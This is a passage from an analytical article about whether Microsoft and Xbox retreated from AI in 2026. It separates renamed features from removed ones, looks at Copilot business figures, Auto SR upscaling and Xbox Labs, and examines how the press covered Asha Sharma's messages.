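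Three weeks later, Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results showed Xbox content and services revenue down 2% for July to September. Total Xbox revenue also fell 2%, according to *Xbox Revenue Declines 2% Year-on-Year* (Nelva, 2026). *Xbox Revenue Fell Slightly in Q1 2027; Outlook Points to Growth* (Kleffmann, 2026) reported that Microsoft nevertheless expected growth in the following quarter, partly because of *Grand Theft Auto VI*.

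Even a strong recovery would be weak evidence about the effect of dropping Copilot. Between May and October Xbox also had cheaper subscriptions, new managers, new games and far fewer employees, any of which could have changed its revenue or reputation more than losing a beta feature in a phone app.

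## Whether this was a retreat from AI

Windows Latest heard the "loudest siren of retreat" in Jacob Andreou's deleted post about removing Copilot. Microsoft was also taking Copilot out of parts of Windows that spring, so the Xbox decision looked like part of a wider withdrawal. But people use the word "retreat" for at least three different acts:

- *Removing an assistant* means taking away a chatbot that people can put questions to, or a button that opens it.
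- *Removing the Copilot name* means giving a feature a different label while it goes on working.
- *Using less AI* means relying on AI for fewer things, either in products or in the work of making them.

A company can do any of these without the others. If Microsoft deleted every Copilot logo and gave all its programmers AI coding tools, it would be using more AI under a different name. A retreat from AI in any strong sense requires using less of it. Outsiders would also find that the hardest of these acts to see, because companies rarely publish how much AI their staff use.

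### Copilot in Windows

On 20 March 2026, about six weeks before Sharma's post, Microsoft published a "commitment to Windows quality" by Pavan Davuluri, its president of Windows and devices. According to Windows Latest, he promised fewer disruptions and less unwanted AI.

Microsoft had good reason to promise this. Windows 11 had a bad 2025, with updates that stopped some business PCs from starting. That year, Satya Nadella said that software was writing 20 to 30 percent of the code in Microsoft's repositories. According to Windows Latest, many users connected the two and blamed Copilot for every crash. They also coined the name "Microslop", which Microsoft blocked on its official Discord servers. The site argued that Apple's $599 MacBook Neo then forced Microsoft to act, but it cited no sales figures.

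Microsoft began with the small programs that come with Windows, removing the "Ask Copilot" button from Photos and from the Snipping Tool, which takes screenshots. This removed only a shortcut, since someone who wants Copilot's opinion of a screenshot can still save the picture and give it to the Copilot app.

Notepad is the clearest case of Microsoft removing only the name. Its AI functions remained under the name "Writing Tools", and someone who used them in February could presumably do the same things in May. Windows Latest concluded that Microsoft wanted to make AI "invisible", like a spellchecker. That seems right for Notepad, but it doesn't fit the Snipping Tool and Photos, where the site reported no renamed replacement for the button.

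In 2025 Microsoft announced "Ask Copilot", an optional taskbar box that would replace the Windows search box and let people talk to Copilot as well as look for files. It reached only a small group of testers, most of them business customers. An update to the consumer Copilot app then dropped support for the box. In August 2026 Microsoft disabled it for the business testers too, and their normal search box came back, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft disables Windows 11's new "Ask Copilot" Taskbar feature*.

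Microsoft said it was removing the Ask Copilot box "temporarily" while it merged its consumer and business Copilot apps and worked on users' feedback, which it didn't describe. The merger is a believable reason for a pause, since the box depended on the apps Microsoft was combining, though companies sometimes call a permanent removal temporary. Windows Central noted that the Copilot team built the box, while a separate Windows team built ordinary search. It expected Ask Copilot to remain optional if it returned.

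Microsoft introduced the "Copilot+ PC" label in 2024 for computers with a chip fast enough to run certain AI features without the internet. In May 2026, Windows Latest described the label as still in use. By 25 September, Giret (2026) had reported in *Microsoft and its PC Partners Are Phasing Out the "Copilot+" Brand* that Microsoft had not used the label to market its latest Surface Pro and Surface Laptop. There is no sign that Microsoft also removed the AI chips from its laptops.

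| Change in 2026 | Did Microsoft remove an assistant? | Did it remove the Copilot name? | Did it use less AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming Copilot on phones | Yes, by Sharma's announcement | Yes, with the assistant | Yes, in that app |
| Gaming Copilot on consoles | No, it cancelled a planned one | No, the name never arrived | No, it gave up a planned use |
| Snipping Tool and Photos | Only a button that opened it | Yes | Perhaps slightly |
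| Notepad | No | Yes | No sign of it |
| "Ask Copilot" on the taskbar | Yes, for testers, "temporarily" | Yes, in that place | Unclear |
| "Copilot+ PC" | No | Yes, on new Surface models | No sign of it |

The most common change in the table is that a feature lost the Copilot name. The phone version of Gaming Copilot is the only clear case of Microsoft withdrawing AI that ordinary customers could use, so the Xbox decision was more drastic than most of Microsoft's changes to Windows. Xbox may have kept the assistant on PCs under another name, but Sharma announced no replacement for the phone version.

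### Copilot in businesses

Microsoft was removing Copilot buttons from Windows while its Copilot sales to employers were growing. According to Windows Latest, the company reported more than 20 million paying business users in spring 2026, up 33% in a few months.

Those figures count subscriptions, and an employer can buy a subscription for a worker who never opens the program. Nadella also offered some evidence of use, saying that weekly use of Copilot in businesses was now on a par with Outlook, Microsoft's email program. He probably meant that people who have Copilot at work use it about as regularly as they use Outlook, not that it has as many users, since Outlook has far more than 20 million. This would be impressive, because most office workers can't avoid email.

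Microsoft was also adding to the business product. It let customers choose models from other companies, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It was also building agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, such as gathering figures from several documents and writing a report.

Microsoft as a whole was not retreating from AI in 2026. Windows Latest called Copilot a huge success with businesses but an "absolute failure" as a personal assistant for gamers and PC users. The site gave subscription figures for businesses but none for consumers, and based its claim of failure mostly on anger online.

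The business figures are also weak evidence about Xbox. People at work want to finish tasks like summarising a long report sooner, but players have chosen to spend their evening on a game. Employers pay for Copilot at work, while players had to decide for themselves whether Gaming Copilot was worth opening.

### The AI features Xbox kept

On 30 April 2026, five days before Sharma's post, Microsoft's *Windows 11 PC gamers* (2026) announced a preview of Automatic Super Resolution, or Auto SR, for Xbox Insiders with a ROG Xbox Ally X. This is a form of the image upscaling that studios and chip makers have used for years, built into Windows. It works roughly like this:

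1. The game draws each picture at a lower resolution than the screen can show, which takes less work.
2. An AI model, trained on many pictures, estimates the detail that a sharper version would contain.
3. Windows shows the player the sharpened picture.

A game that draws at 1080p instead of 1440p, a common resolution for gaming monitors, computes 44% fewer pixels for each picture (about 2.1 million instead of 3.7 million). It can use the time it saves to run more smoothly. The added detail is an estimate, so Microsoft promised only "1440p-like" detail.

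Microsoft recommended the feature for playing on a larger screen with the handheld docked. Insiders could choose which games used it through Game Bar, which also contained Gaming Copilot. Xbox added this AI control within a week of announcing that it would withdraw its AI assistant from phones.

The other AI feature is the automatic highlight reel, which Xbox gave to Insiders with an Ally in March. Sharma didn't mention highlight reels or Auto SR on 5 May. The inference that Xbox kept them is based on that omission, as it is for the PC version of Gaming Copilot, though there is no report that Xbox dropped either.

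There is no good evidence that players minded Auto SR and highlight reels less than a chatbot. The surveys of players seem to contain no question about either feature, and Xbox has not published usage figures for them. Both were previews for Insiders who owned a particular handheld, so few people could have tried them and complained, while Gaming Copilot was available to adults in nearly every country.

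What can be compared is the features themselves, set against the complaints that people actually made about Gaming Copilot.

| Complaint about Gaming Copilot | Auto SR | Highlight reels |
|---|---|---|
| It gave wrong answers | Gives no answers, but can get visual detail wrong | Give no answers, but can pick dull moments |
| It captured the screen | Processes the game's pictures continuously | Have to record play |
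| It used guide writers' work | Doesn't need guides | Don't need guides |
| It might slow games down | Should make them faster | No published test |
| Microsoft installed it without asking | Insiders signed up for previews | Insiders signed up for previews |

The row about screen capture is the most surprising, because Auto SR processes far more images of the game than an assistant that takes a screenshot when someone asks a question. In the October 2025 dispute over Gaming Copilot, people were worried about where the images went and whether Microsoft trained on them. If they had objected to any software that looked at their screens, they should have objected more to Auto SR. Auto SR gives them less reason to worry about where images go, because upscaling has to happen on the device. Sending every frame to a server and back would take much too long.

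The surveys indirectly support the idea that players prefer this kind of AI. GameDiscoverCo's respondents were more willing to accept AI for technical tasks than for creative ones, and upscaling is clearly technical. But Quantic Foundry found that half of its respondents disliked even AI that quietly adjusts a game's difficulty, so being unobtrusive isn't enough to make an AI feature popular.

Sharma seems to have made a similar distinction in June, when she praised AI in graphics while explaining why she had dropped the assistant. Her comments are evidence of her opinion, and she may well have known things about players' behaviour that Xbox hasn't published.

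### Xbox Labs

Sharma's next large decision about technology was to set up a group called Xbox Labs, which she announced to staff on 13 October 2026. Gematsu's *Xbox announces Xbox Labs to explore 'emerging technologies'* (2026) reprinted her full message. Scott Van Vliet, Xbox's chief technology officer, leads the group, which Sharma described as a small number of "game makers, engineers and scientists". Their job is to turn new ideas into things players and developers can try.

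She was responding to a craze in the previous weeks for decompiling games, which means turning a finished program back into something like the code its programmers wrote. With that code, hobbyists could rebuild a Windows game to run on Apple's chips or in a web browser, or mix games together. VGC's *Asha Sharma forms 'Xbox Labs' in response to explosion of AI-powered mods* (2026) gave the examples of Mario jumping in *Elden Ring* and *Call of Duty* running in a browser, and reported that people had made such things with Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic.

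Sharma thought these experiments challenged the tie between a game and the machine it runs on, and the line between playing games and making them. She thought they could make great games easier to access, give old games new life, and turn more players into creators. Labs would work in the open, share its tools with other developers, and judge itself by whether more people were playing and creating.

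This message is bold for a company that sells consoles, since one reason to buy a console is that some games won't run on anything else. Sharma acknowledged that the changes challenged "our existing business models" even though they were good for players. She also promised that Xbox's priorities, including its hardware, would stay the same. It isn't clear that Xbox can change its business models and keep those priorities if the experiments succeed, but a small research group is an inexpensive way to find out.

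Many of the mashups also used games without their owners' permission. Parreno (2026) observed in *XBOX CEO Asha Sharma Announces XBOX LABS* that other companies would have threatened legal action. Sharma promised only that Xbox would be a responsible steward of intellectual property, and didn't explain what Labs would do about a mashup containing somebody else's game.

### Whether the Labs message was about AI

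The terms "AI" and "artificial intelligence" appear nowhere in the message, and journalists handled this in different ways.

| Outlet | What it published | What Sharma wrote |
|---|---|---|
| VGC | She "says AI mod explosion has changed assumptions" | "These experiments challenge long-held assumptions" |
| Radio Times, by Law | A new division "in response to AI mash-up games" | Games "remixed into the source code of another" |
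| Pure Xbox, by Gilbert | What "appears" to be an experimental AI division | A small group to explore "emerging ideas" |
| GeekWire, by Bishop | A team for "game remixes, ports and other new frontiers" | Much the same |

VGC was the least careful, because it attributed to Sharma a phrase she hadn't used. Law used "AI" in her own description of the mashups, which is fair, but then concluded that Xbox had got caught up in an AI "rat race". Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft forms 'Xbox Labs' to explore game remixes*, stayed closest to Sharma's wording by keeping AI out of the headline and summary.

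Parreno took the omission at face value, speculating that Sharma had correctly noticed that some of the projects didn't use AI and was reacting to the fans who made them. This may be true of some projects, since people were decompiling games by hand long before AI could do it. But his article doesn't quote the most important passage in Sharma's message, where she called coding "the first major workload for agents" and explained that agents can write a program, run it and check whether it works. Gematsu printed the message in full.

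"Agents" here can only mean AI agents. Sharma then argued that games share many of the same properties, and said that people spend more than 72 billion hours a year playing Xbox games, roughly five times as long as the whole world spends writing code. So Sharma did discuss AI in the message, and gave it as a reason for Xbox to have a role, while avoiding the word "AI".

The first half of her argument is good. An agent can improve a game the way it improves other programs, by running it, seeing what fails and trying again, although a test can catch a crash far more easily than a boring level. The comparison of hours is much weaker, because an agent might take over the work of coding, but nobody wants one to play their games for them. The 72 billion hours show that Xbox has a large audience, which would matter if many of those players wanted to make things.

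Her reason for avoiding the word "AI" is unknown. Players' hostility to AI in games is an obvious possible reason, and as a former president of CoreAI, she is unlikely to have left the word out by accident.

### An Xbox strategist's remarks

Five days after the Labs announcement, Brandon Stirrup, a senior business strategy manager at Microsoft, gave that explanation for the whole industry. He argued on X that gaming was moving slowly because its customers disliked AI, and that its leaders were afraid to talk about it. He also wrote that he would accept the consequences if "hundreds at Xbox can stop pretending that they're not using AI". Gilbert (2026) collected his posts from 18 and 19 October in *Microsoft Employee Shares Their 'Truth' About AI Usage At Xbox & Beyond*.

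In *We're using AI*, Hales (2026) reported Stirrup's claim that he could lose his job for telling the truth. Stirrup had also described making a "bad but improvable" game in three hours by vibe coding, which means telling an AI what a program should do and letting it write the code. He wondered how good the game could become with two helpers and a year.

Stirrup's main claim is easy to believe, since more than a third of the industry professionals in GDC's survey used generative AI at work. But "using AI" could mean anything from summarising a meeting to drawing a character, and players would feel very differently about those. None of the posts Gilbert reproduced names a game or a task. Stirrup works in business strategy, so he may know more about presentations than about art or level design. He also did not claim that Xbox had used more AI since it dropped Gaming Copilot.

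He was wrong that leaders throughout the industry are afraid to discuss AI. Law reported that Capcom, the Japanese publisher, had recently told a technology conference that it planned to build AI into its game engine, the software its games run on. The remark about fear fits Sharma's message much better than Capcom's.

### The anniversary statement

Sharma avoided the word again on 12 November, in a statement for Xbox's 25th anniversary that Gilbert (2026) quoted at length in *Asha Sharma Issues Statement On Xbox's 25th Anniversary*. Much of the statement was history and thanks, including engraved consoles for the 111 people who had been at Xbox from the beginning. Near the end she turned to the next 25 years.

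She argued that modern games had become so expensive and risky that "too many ideas never become games". She wrote that the scale of what people could create had depended on how many workers and how much money they had, but that this was starting to change. She predicted that a small team would be able to build worlds that now take hundreds of developers and hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the largest studios would be able to go as far beyond today's games as *Microsoft Flight Simulator 2024* is beyond the 1982 original.

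Sharma named no technology that would do this. Goldman (2026) named AI in the headline of an article for the Polish magazine CD-Action, *Na 25-lecie marki szefowa Xboksa chwali przede wszystkim AI* ("For the brand's 25th anniversary, the head of Xbox praises above all AI"). Goldman acknowledged only near the end of the article that the phrase "artificial intelligence" appears nowhere in Sharma's text, and added that surely nobody was naive enough to think Sharma meant something else.

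Goldman is almost certainly right about that. Sharma wrote that a single person would "soon" have powers that once required entire nations, and no other technology in 2026 would lead anyone to expect this. "Above all" is wrong, though, because most of the statement is about the past. Highton (2026), in *XBOX CEO Asha Sharma's Full Memo on '25 YEARS OF XBOX'*, introduced the same text as a discussion of the company's progress over 25 years, with no hint that it contained a prediction about AI.

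Goldman also worried that if one programmer can do the work of 100, the other 99 will have to look for other work. Sharma's text allows for a more hopeful outcome, in which the 100 make far more ambitious games or split up and make many small ones. The outcome depends on how many more games people will buy. Xbox had announced about 3,200 job losses four months earlier, so its staff had reason to take Goldman's worry seriously.

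### The case that Xbox turned away from AI

Gaming Copilot was the AI product Xbox had advertised most directly to players. Sharma withdrew it from phones, where people were using it, and cancelled it on consoles less than two months after her staff had promised it to developers. Removing Copilot was Xbox's first public decision about AI since April, when she and Matt Booty left the company's approach to AI open and promised to "share more as we learn and decide", as VGC's *Xbox confirms it's 'reevaluating' exclusivity as it shares future mission statement* reported.

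Her later statements also fit this. In 2025 Xbox put an AI brand in a product's name and promoted the product for months. In October and November 2026 its chief executive wrote two messages about the future of games without using the term "AI". If Xbox still thought AI would attract players, it would probably advertise it.

Xbox turned away from selling AI to players, but there is no evidence that it used less AI overall. Fatima Kardar kept her job in charge of gaming AI, four of the newcomers in May came from CoreAI, and Auto SR had gone into preview the week before. Sharma isn't known to have cancelled any other AI project. A company that had lost faith in AI would also be unlikely to found a research group on the argument that agents can build games.

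### The case that AI moved from the player's screen to the making of games

This account explains more of what happened. In May, Sharma dropped an assistant that talked to people while they played. In October she set up a group to explore what AI agents could do for games, and in November she predicted that small teams would soon build enormous worlds. If Stirrup is right, many of her staff were already using AI at work by then. The decision also makes business sense, because a cheaper way to make games could save a studio tens of millions of dollars, while an assistant might save a player ten minutes on a boss.

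But Xbox kept some AI features for players. Auto SR processes the picture on the player's screen, highlight reels choose clips from the player's own game, and Sharma announced nothing about removing Gaming Copilot from PCs. AI also wasn't new to game development at Microsoft. Parreno pointed out that Xbox already had an AI project, linking to a report about Muse, a model that learns from recordings of play and generates new footage of a game. Microsoft introduced Muse in February 2025, a month before it announced Gaming Copilot.

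Xbox was working on AI for both players and developers all along, so "moved" is the wrong word for its decision in May to give up one product for players. Nobody has reported that it transferred the assistant's engineers or budget to Labs, which it founded five months later.

Labs isn't strictly AI for developers. Sharma wants it to help players become "creators and co-creators", and a tool that let someone put Steve from *Minecraft* into another game would be AI for players, probably running on the same screen as the game. She didn't name a first project or give a date for one.
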